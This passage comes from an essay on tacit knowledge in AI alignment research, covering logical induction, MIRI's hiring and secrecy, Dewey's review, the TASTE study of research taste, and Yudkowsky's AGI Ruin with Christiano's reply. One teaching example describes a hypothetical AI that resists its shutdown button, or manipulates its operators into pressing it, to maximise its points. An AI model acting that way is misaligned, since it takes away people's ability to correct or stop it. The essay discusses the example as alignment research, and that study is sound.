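The next step was harder, because "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Garrabrant and colleagues therefore collected seventeen requirements that people had proposed over the decades. For example, the method should be computable. If a reasoner knows that two statements exclude each other, the probabilities it assigns them should add to no more than 1, even before either is settled. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits of π should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being 7. Nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner.

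One of the more doubtful requirements is that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, which epistemic logicians often require. Polanyi would have rejected this outright. Garrabrant and colleagues were unsure it is desirable, since a reasoner may perhaps have implicit knowledge, and it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop.

Mathematicians had also proved that no method can meet the whole list. One requirement concerns general claims, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As a reasoner checks more cases, its confidence in a true claim of this kind should approach certainty. This requirement conflicts with two others, that the method be computable and that its beliefs be logically consistent in the long run. The proof doesn't show which requirement to drop, and Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the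 one about general claims. Their choice is easy to defend, because a method that nobody can compute is not much use as a model of a limited reasoner, though this argument doesn't prove it was the right one.

### Beliefs as prices

The object they found is a kind of stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it must buy or sell the share.

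Suppose a statement costs 0.55 and its negation 0.35. One of the two must be true, so a trader who buys both pays 0.90 for something worth 1. The trader gains 0.10 without knowing which is true, and can do it again the next day. If the prices added up to more than 1, the trader would sell both instead.

Now let the trader buy fewer shares as the mispricing shrinks. If the two prices fall short of 1 by g, the trader buys g shares of each statement, and makes g × g. With the prices above, that is 0.1 of a share of each and a profit of 0.01. After many days the total profit is

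g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …

where g₁ is the gap on the first day, and so on. The trader never risks a loss, so the only way for the market to keep the profit finite is to let the gap shrink towards zero. A reasoner whom this trader cannot exploit must therefore learn that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Many of the proofs about logical induction work in the same way: describe a bad habit, then describe a trader who would get rich from it.

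Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting arguments to defend ordinary probability theory in the 1930s. Their standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited computation, because anyone who has calculated a digit of π can win money from someone who has not. "Logical Induction" therefore limits the traders' computation too.

### The criterion

In a shorter paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put the criterion roughly as follows: no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast, and that has a finite tolerance for risk, should earn unlimited profits. The exact version needs four definitions:

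- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, in which every statement has a price between 0 and 1.
- A *deductive process* is a computable and growing list of theorems, such as those a community of mathematicians has proved by a given day.
- A *trader* produces a rule each day for turning the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. The size of the orders must vary continuously with the prices. An *efficiently computable* trader can work out the rule for day n in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
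- To decide whether a trader *exploits* the market, value the trader's cash and shares each day in every possible world that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

A market is a *logical inductor* over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, then on day 9 the trader has still lost $4.50 in some possible world. From day 10, the trader is ahead by $0.50 per share in every possible world. By day 100 the profit is $50, and it keeps growing. A gambler who makes ever larger bets to stay ahead does not count as exploiting the market, because the possible losses have no limit.

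Shares can be worth more than they cost even if they never pay out. Suppose neither of two statements can ever be proved, but it can be proved that at least one of them is true. A trader who buys ten shares of each, at 0.20 and 0.30 dollars a share, spends 5 dollars on shares worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world.

It is not obvious that such a market can exist, because the prices have to depend on what the traders will do, and the traders look at the prices. For example, the market might trade the statement "This statement is true if and only if its price is less than 50 cents." Below 50 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price will stop the trading. The criterion therefore requires continuity, so that a trader who moves from buying to selling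 must pass through a price at which they do neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues used this fact to build an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain only a negligible amount. A reader can check that the construction works without learning how anyone thought of it, as with the number k + l in the proof about even numbers.

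### What the criterion guarantees

The prices of a logical inductor converge. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 0.20 each time. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1, every refutable statement has probability 0, and the probabilities of undecidable statements are consistent with one another.

A slow proof-checker could achieve some of this just by waiting for proofs. The more interesting guarantee is that a logical inductor gets ahead of the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general and each run takes far longer than the last. For each n, let φₙ be the statement that run n outputs one of these numbers. It is easy to write down and can be proved only by waiting for the run to finish. Yet if Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of φₙ on day n, then

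Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Eventually the logical inductor is nearly sure of the nth statement by day n, however long its proof will take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, a rigorous mathematician who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The logical inductor also learns the 10 per cent rule for the digits of π, if they are hard to predict, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

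"Logical Induction" designs its algorithm to meet only two of seventeen requirements, that it be computable and that traders cannot exploit it, and then proves that ten others follow. This is the best evidence that the researchers found the right definition, since there would be no reason to expect a definition pieced together from a list of requirements to satisfy others as well. The evidence is not quite independent, because they knew the whole list when they chose the no-exploitation criterion.

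None of these theorems bounds how long the learning takes. Exploitation requires unlimited profit, so a finite number of days with bad prices does not disqualify a market. Someone could replace the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a question that their criterion cannot answer. Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. They were tempted to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by 2, and they asked how much more was justified. The criterion allows any price for any one statement on any one day. They acknowledge this kind of limitation, calling the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't determine what is worth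 thinking about, which a reasoner with limited time has to do.

### Choices that no theorem dictated

Several parts of the definition could have been different. Garrabrant and colleagues allow traders polynomial time because this has convenient mathematical properties, though a stricter limit would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster. They call their exact definition of a trading rule "somewhat arbitrary" and say the rules need only be continuous, quick to write down, and expressive enough to catch a variety of mistakes in the prices.

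They also had a philosophical reason for making the reasoner write down its probabilities each day. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but have to count if there are fourteen ones. The written record separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

All these choices are published, usually with the reasons for them, so they are not tacit. Someone who wants to do similar work on another idea still has to make new choices. The paper gives them one worked example, like one of the master's games in Polanyi's remark about chess.

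### Deconfusion, Faraday and Maxwell

In 2018, Nate Soares explained why MIRI cared about results that had no immediate use. He wanted to resolve confusions about ideas like "alignment" so that future developers would have a clear view of the problem. He called this *deconfusion*, which he described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

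When he was ten, Soares was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + infinity = infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no coherent answer, but Soares had one by the age of twenty because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He could use Georg Cantor's ideas without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

Soares thinks the history of science has many such cases. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a formal language that expressed those pages in three lines. Archimedes could solve some calculus problems long before anybody could teach calculus as a subject. In both cases, Soares thinks, the field grew quickly only after somebody had formalised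 the intuitions and other researchers could learn them accurately.

On this view, ideas are tacit only temporarily. Apprenticeship would matter most while a field is young, and less once somebody has found the right definitions.

The examples support this for *concepts*, but they are less convincing about the skill of finding them. A physics student can learn Maxwell's equations in a term without acquiring Faraday's ability to guess what a new experiment will show. Faraday's notes also conveyed his intuition better than the story suggests, since Maxwell learned from reading them. Maxwell's own version was much longer than three lines, and others condensed it later, so writing the intuition down took several people several decades.

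Soares also chose cases that ended well. Scientists have had strong intuitions that nobody could formalise because there was nothing in them, but these cases are seldom retold. While an intuition is still vague, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has substance, as Faraday's did.

One of Soares's own unfinished examples shows how vague the first step can be. A program that plays Go reasons only about a board, and some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Ancient hunters reasoned well about the world without knowing any physics, so an accurate theory of it can't be necessary. It is also unclear why a confused picture of a forest full of spirits should count as a representation of reality when a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused, and nobody has yet produced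 a list of requirements or a theorem.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Some researchers in the field see little use for experiments, though an experiment is a natural way to test whether a definition fits the world. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, argues that the work is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Scientists look for a theory that explains their observations and test its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but he works by reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. He is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

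Altair says he has never felt that he needed an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and would be dangerous to build. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before there were modern computers to experiment on. Altair grants that Archimedes could not have done the same, because nothing in his experience would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine.

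In a reply to Altair's post, a critic objects that a theory of agents can already be tested on people and current AI systems. If it explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about future machines. The critic also thinks that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that people forget how much more elegant mathematics never applied to the world than did.

Another reader answers that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that some of science's best concepts, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity, came from thought alone. The critic replies that physicists then tested those ideas against observations. I think the critic has the stronger argument.

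AI agents have now formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which also makes it harder to accept Altair's claim that existing AI models do not display what he studies.

Mathematics can sometimes give evidence about whether a definition is right, without experiments. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in ways that looked different, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. This made it much more plausible that both had captured the ordinary idea of computation. The ten requirements that follow from the logical induction criterion are similar but weaker evidence for that criterion.

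The post *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* describes the field's use of mathematics as "scrying", which means staring hard at one thing to learn about another. MIRI's researchers worked on logical induction in the hope of becoming less confused about agents that are part of the world they reason about, not to build an AI system out of it. According to the post, nobody has a theory of when this works, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a piece of mathematics is worth the effort. Researchers can also become so interested in the mathematics that they forget the question they started with. Checking the proofs does not prevent this, because a theorem can be true without helping to answer that question.

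The author also considers an AI system that could settle any conjecture. Yes-or-no answers alone would not help much, because ideas for the next conjecture come from the proofs and the intuitions behind them. Full proofs would be more useful, but the author worries that researchers get less practice from reading proofs than from writing them. In the same post, the author credits a textbook on computational complexity with greatly enriching their concepts for thinking about intelligence, despite having done hardly any research in that area. So a good book can teach the concepts, but using them in research may take practice.

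### Daniel Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's mathematical research. Open Philanthropy was a large funder and had already given MIRI a grant. Dewey focused on the part of the research that aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, which includes work on logical uncertainty.

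Dewey had talked to MIRI's researchers many times, but often came away without a clear statement of why they thought the work was so important. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours on conversations and drafts, trying to write a detailed case for it, but no detailed version seemed both faithful to MIRI's views and persuasive. He settled for a simple argument that mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system could be catastrophic, and that people who do not understand what they are building will make many mistakes.

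He agreed with much of this, but doubted that the research would help. He gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, assuming it matured and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He knew of no case where such a complete description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system.

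He also gave weight to the lack of support from AI researchers. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the funder's technical advisers had reviewed MIRI papers the year before. Their reviews were mostly unfavourable about the work's potential to reduce risk, but they generally described the papers accurately, and some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive. They seem to have followed the mathematics and disagreed about whether it mattered, which a proof can't settle.

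Dewey did not think a lack of supporters settles the question. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. He also thought MIRI's more optimistic view had more than a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

Soares replied that basic theory has often shown people which tools to use, citing the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face both kinds of uncertainty, so he expected understanding logical uncertainty to help generally rather than to prevent any particular failure.

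If MIRI's researchers had a tacit sense of what was worth doing, Dewey did not pick it up in many hours of conversation with them. That is not a strong test, because he discussed the research with them but did not work on it beside them. Much of the disagreement was also about the future, particularly whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of 2017. Dewey said that much of his remaining hope for the research came from the possibility that it would not. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained on data, which so far supports the sceptics on that point.

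### Do experienced researchers agree on what is worth doing?

Dewey's reviewers judged finished papers, but research taste is the ability to judge a line of work before the results are in. The most careful attempt to measure it in AI safety, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), concerns experiments. It tests whether AI models can tell which research proposals experienced researchers prefer, which first required measuring how much the researchers agree with one another.

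Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part, and four of them read the proposals for each question. These four scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Two researchers comparing the same two proposals initially agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and afterwards researchers from different pairs agreed 49 per cent of the time. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68 per cent of the time.

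For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. In a blog post about the study, they also give an estimate of 83 per cent, based on the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals. They selected the comparisons by one researcher's confidence and scores, without looking at whether others agreed, so the agreement is real, but it applies only to the clearest cases.

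The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
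| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Some of these reasons for disagreement have nothing to do with taste. A researcher can correct a misreading or look up earlier work, and a clearer text would remove other disagreements. The two most common reasons are closer to what people mean by taste, and suggest that experienced researchers differ in it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* adds that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

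The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time. The others did about as well as chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 60 per cent only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48 per cent at low effort. With only 92 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

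Some of the models' errors were much cruder than a lack of taste, so their poor results don't show that research taste is tacit. They changed their answers when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although their written instructions told them not to. Fable 5 did better on proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69 per cent. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often learned only which techniques particular researchers liked, a mistake that a student can also make with a supervisor.

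The study offers little direct evidence about agent foundations, because every proposal was for empirical work, such as building a model with a deliberate fault, and all ten judges were empirical researchers. Nobody carried out the projects, so the results show which proposals the judges preferred, not which would have succeeded. Conceptual researchers might agree even less, because they rarely get results that correct their judgement. They might also agree more if they all learned from the same few people, but that agreement would not show that they were right.

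## MIRI's efforts to find, train and replace researchers

Dewey talked with MIRI's researchers to assess their work. MIRI spent years looking for people who wanted to join them, and its documents describe how it chose and trained these people and how disappointed its leaders were with the results.

### An atypical breed of mathematician

In 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI had previously known only one way to speed up its research, adding a "relatively atypical" type of mathematician. It had also required an extremely close fit on research taste. A group might require this because taste matters and nobody knows how to teach it, or because the group has no test of good work apart from its members' opinions. In both cases recruits would agree with their colleagues from the first day, so their agreement is little evidence of what they learned there.

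Soares thought a new programme, begun in 2017, would make hiring easier. It grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and its best-known researcher. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, making many small corrections to a network's weights until its outputs improve. The finished weights are very hard to interpret, so MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

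This work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. Programmers could ask whether their code type-checked, meaning the computer had confirmed that its parts fitted together, or whether there was a proof. MIRI could therefore use good engineers from many backgrounds. They needed the skill of a high-end Google programmer, but no doctorate, research experience or machine learning training. MIRI still wanted people whose taste was fairly close to its own, and those on the most exciting projects had to work in Berkeley.

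However, better feedback on the code did not mean better feedback on whether the research served its purpose, because a program can type-check and still have nothing to do with alignment, just as a correct theorem can. Soares admitted that, for the time being, people would have to recognise any deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### Workshops, fellowships and hires

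MIRI recruited engineers mainly through a four-and-a-half-day workshop called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI paid the participants' expenses and ran the workshop with help from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist, admitted only people he judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". Participants tried to understand the risks of AI and covered a good deal of material on how to reason. Shlegeris could also help skilled programmers take time off work to build their skills through a retraining programme.

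Mathematicians interested in agent foundations could become summer fellows or interns. In summer 2018, MIRI took 30 fellows and six interns.

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. In December 2019, it reported that it had added eight and that a ninth would start in February (MIRI, 2019). That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. Most hires and job trials came out of the workshops. MIRI held eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Other AI safety organisations had also hired workshop participants. MIRI expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

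MIRI found almost as many people as it had planned to, and it could pay them. In 2020 its donors gave about $6.4 million, and it spent slightly more than $7.4 million.

The hiring numbers don't show how much the workshops taught. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, which is long enough to notice a promising colleague but very short for an apprenticeship. Shlegeris had also screened the participants beforehand, and some of those MIRI hired already had impressive records. One had worked at Google and OpenAI, and another had done research on dark matter and neural networks as an undergraduate.

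### From steady progress to failure

By the end of 2019 the new programme was going more slowly than Soares had expected, but he reported a sense of steady progress and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would puzzle over a difficulty for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of ordering, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so long on his own confusion, but expected more exciting results before too long.

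A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI was also moving too slowly, given how soon it thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments.

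If MIRI carried the programme out badly, its researchers may have lacked a teachable skill. But if the theory was wrong, better training would only have helped them pursue it further. Soares, who was in a much better position to judge than any outsider, did not know which was the cause.

His sense of steady progress turned out to be unreliable. The Glasgow physicists had felt just as sure about the sapphire crystals, but they could keep measuring until they got a high reading. MIRI's researchers had nothing comparable to measure, so they could feel less confused each week without getting closer to an answer.

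Working closely together may have helped MIRI's staff see when to change direction. During the pandemic, many of them lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside, and reported that research and coordination felt faster. They tried more experiments that could change their minds, and so changed direction more often. The biggest change was to give up on the 2017 programme. Greater readiness to change direction is a less familiar benefit of personal contact, though in a year with so many other disruptions it is hard to credit the living arrangements alone.

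MIRI's other lines of work continued. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without first fixing the boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. MIRI counted these as its most interesting public work of the year. The failure was therefore limited to one programme, though it was the one MIRI's leaders had been most excited about.

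### What secrecy cost

Outsiders can't work out why the 2017 programme failed, because MIRI published very little of it. In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Soares justified the policy by arguing that an insight into alignment might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. He said that researchers who worried about this held back from having ideas, and reported thinking more freely in rooms and retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares expected half-confused thoughts to be of little use to them.

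He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since there would be fewer chances to try working together. It would get less feedback from visitors and people at other institutions, and researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.

This is the clearest case of relational tacit knowledge in MIRI's history, because secrecy was one of the reasons Collins gave for knowledge staying unwritten. The tiling agents problem is an example. Suppose an agent that acts only on what it can prove wants to build a successor that reasons as well as it does. It would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. The agent therefore can't fully trust an equal successor. While working mainly on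 the new programme, Soares came across a solution to the original version of this problem. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was spending little time on writing papers. Until it appeared, a newcomer who learned the field from its literature would not have known that MIRI had a solution.

Soares wrote that he and other senior MIRI staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why. He apologised that his papers for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of conveying what he had previously been confused about. When he met people who had tried to infer MIRI's motives from its papers, he often found deep misunderstandings.

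An author can usually explain which confusion a theorem was meant to remove. *Logical Induction* does this by describing two reasons someone might be unsure what a program will output. A reader's failure to see a theorem's purpose is therefore weak evidence that the researchers knew something they couldn't put into words.

Soares also described a slower way of learning, in which people absorb MIRI's outlook over months or years. He said many who ended up agreeing with MIRI had first found its outlook weird or silly. He recommended this only to readers who thought that changing their minds this way would mean MIRI was on to something, rather than that everyone had been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". His warning is fair, because people can pick up mistakes through long immersion as easily as they pick up skills.

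### The missing homework exercises

Yudkowsky has tried to explain his way of thinking at length in public. In September 2021 he discussed it with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic about alignment, in a series of online chats that Soares moderated. In the first chat, they kept returning to what Yudkowsky calls deep patterns of problem-solving. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system that becomes good enough at one hard task, such as research, will probably have learned patterns that also make it good at pursuing goals in general. Ngo asked him to spell the patterns out.

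Yudkowsky answered that telling people about them did not work. He said people might need homework exercises to see how one structure appears in many places, but he had "not figured out the homework exercises". He compared this to learning that the order of addition doesn't matter. One child generalises at once from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, while another has to see it with apples and then again with money. He remembered being young enough to think that, with a clever enough method, he might add 3 to 5 and get 7. He also recalled Feynman's story about physics students who had learned in class that "a medium with an index" polarises reflected light, but did not realise that this applied to sunlight reflected off water.

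One of his suggestions was about expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. In the second transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss an exercise in which students have to find a way to take money from somebody whose choices allegedly break this rule. For example, suppose somebody would pay 10 cents to swap an apple for a pear, 10 cents to swap a pear for a plum, and 10 cents to swap a plum for an apple. If they start with an apple, after three swaps they have an apple again and are 30 cents poorer, and the cycle can continue until their money runs out. No set of numbers describes these preferences, because the pear would have to be worth more than the apple, the plum more than the pear, and the apple more than the plum.

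Yudkowsky thought doing this "a few dozen times" might help. The harder cases would not look like cycles at first, and students would have to find the flaw themselves. Finding a trader that can exploit a market, as in the proofs about logical induction, is a similar exercise.

He also had an exercise in mind for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. Students would try to design an AI that lets people press its shutdown button, and a teacher would show them why each design fails. Suppose the AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody switches it off first. It will try to keep people away from the button. A student might try to fix this by also giving it points for shutting down when the button is pressed. If the reward is 12 points, the AI does best if somebody presses the button, so it might frighten its operators into doing so. If the reward is 8, it still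 resists. At exactly 10 it has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. After enough failures, students might begin to see why Yudkowsky thinks accepting correction goes against the nature of anything that is good at achieving goals.

But he expected many of them to announce instead that they would build an AI that does not use points. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to every refutation with a more complicated machine. He would then have to teach them why the structure that makes an AI effective is still there when nobody has written it down as numbers. He had tried to write this up once or twice, but thought the attempts had not been enough because readers did fewer exercises than he had done, although they needed more. He believed he had a particular talent for this kind of mathematics.

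In this account, talent and practice can partly replace each other, and what is missing is a set of exercises that somebody could write down. This makes Yudkowsky's difficulty look at least partly relational, since a learner would need the exercises more than they would need him. However, he did not know which exercises to set. A teacher who learned something quickly may never have noticed the steps that other people need.

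Yudkowsky also said that few readers of his earlier writing had absorbed the deep principles he was trying to point to. Most had instead picked up a vague spirit of how to reason and argue, he said, because they saw it repeatedly in many blog posts. If he is right, people can learn a style of thought from print without meeting its author, but they may miss the part the author most wanted to teach.

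Ngo offered to stop being sceptical for a while and try to learn, but he also doubted that the theory was right. In the second conversation he asked for examples of successful predictions from expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the theory predicts people want some things more than others, think some outcomes likelier than others, and combine the two when they choose. Ngo thought a theory used to make such strong claims about future AI should have produced some less obvious successes by now. Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people had to reason from these as well as they could, even though the facts were already known.

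Ngo's objection matters for training because money-pump exercises do not test whether powerful AI systems will be built around the same structure. A student who does dozens of them will probably get better at finding exploitable choices, and others can check whether they have improved. But if the student starts to see the structure everywhere, practice may be the reason, even if the structure is not that common.

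### Yudkowsky on replacing himself

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which is also on MIRI's website. Most of the reasons are about the technical problem, but three are about the people who might solve it.

In item 39, he writes that he worked out the dangers without anyone persuading him, and has little hope for people who wait for a persuasive argument. He calls the ability to notice such dangers unprompted "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery", and says, "I do not know how to train it into others." He thinks it probably has to do with refusing to follow scripts, coping with a field in chaos, and what he calls security mindset, roughly the habit of always looking for ways a system could fail.

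In item 40, Yudkowsky rejects hiring famous geniuses from other fields for $5 million each. They made their names in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad ones, and may do less well without such feedback. He thinks they couldn't recognise good alignment work, and that their funders couldn't either unless he supervised them closely. He concedes that highly talented people who are interested and have done the reading are more likely than others to contribute, especially if they are still in their twenties.

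In item 41 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky writes that reading the list cannot make anybody a core alignment researcher, because that requires the ability to write it from scratch with no prompting. He says he "tried really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse. Nobody else wrote such a list during the five years or so when he was too busy to do it, and he takes this as a sign that nobody else could.

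Item 32 suggests why Yudkowsky might expect such a skill to be hard to teach. He writes there that words "only trace our real thoughts" and that most human thinking never reaches the surface, a view Polanyi would have shared. But Yudkowsky draws a conclusion about machines, which is that imitating human text is probably not enough to make an AI powerful.

Yudkowsky's statement about training others deserves some weight, because he had tried and had no obvious motive to report a failure. But it is one teacher's opinion of his pupils, and his standard makes success almost impossible. If the essential ability is to see the dangers without being told, anyone who learns to see them from Yudkowsky fails the test, so he would conclude that the skill can't be taught even if his teaching had worked.

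One reader commented that no other field works like this, and that nobody expects people who work on climate change to have discovered it independently.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted much of the list, including that AI could well disempower humanity and that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most relevant technical problems. But he rejected item 41. He thought Yudkowsky's list was mainly rhetoric or teaching material, and that other researchers had no reason to prioritize writing one. He also thought its choice of topics reflected Yudkowsky's own interests, and that it mostly collected points people had made before.

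Christiano also cited a counterexample that ARC had already published, its report on eliciting latent knowledge. This is the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows about things they cannot see. He counted at least ten difficulties in the report that were as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of these were also in Yudkowsky's list, such as the problem that an AI trained on human judgements will learn the judges' mistakes. Christiano thought the other half were, if anything, more important.

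ARC's researchers had read Yudkowsky and talked to him, so the difficulties that also appear in his list are limited evidence that other people can find new ones. The difficulties that are not in his list are better evidence. Personal contact may have helped ARC's researchers. The report's other authors were Ajeya Cotra, who had been working with Yudkowsky in 2021 to write down his intuitions, and Mark Xu, whose first mentor in the field was a MIRI researcher. But neither had to pass Yudkowsky's test of starting from nothing.

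The fact that nobody else wrote such a list is poor evidence that nobody else could, because people also had other reasons not to. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research had privately written down many of the disagreements with Yudkowsky that Christiano published. The student kept them private because polishing them would take a lot of work, a newcomer's reputation was at stake, and somebody better known was likely to do it anyway. Other readers said Yudkowsky's harsh judgements discouraged people from proposing ideas at all.

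Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's expertise as well as his conclusions. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how hard the problem was. Christiano thought it showed little, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He added that if Yudkowsky had good intuitions he could not put into arguments, they should at least let him make better predictions than other people.

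This is a sensible way to test a tacit skill, because the expert does not have to explain anything. The results so far do not favour Yudkowsky, but they are not decisive. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026), a post that looks back at the list, judged Christiano to have been more accurate than Yudkowsky, though not by a huge margin. The commenter also believed Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

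### Was there a skill to pass on?

In another online discussion in September 2021, somebody asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the researchers present if he were in charge. He replied that his first thought was "I don't know", and later asked what other people were supposed to do when he wasn't sure what to try himself. But he claimed to foresee many dead ends that others missed.

This suggests that he could teach the skill of criticism but had no working method for solving the problem. A student could have learned everything he knew and still not made the progress he hoped for. To that extent, the field had no settled content to pass on, which may also explain why the 2017 programme failed.

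MIRI's researchers also did not share a single approach. MIRI wrote in 2019 that its more mathematical work followed each researcher's own models and taste, and that it did not expect everyone to see the problem the same way. Abram Demski, for example, had recently moved away from the field's traditional decision theory towards theories of learning. These differences make it difficult to say which taste a recruit should acquire.

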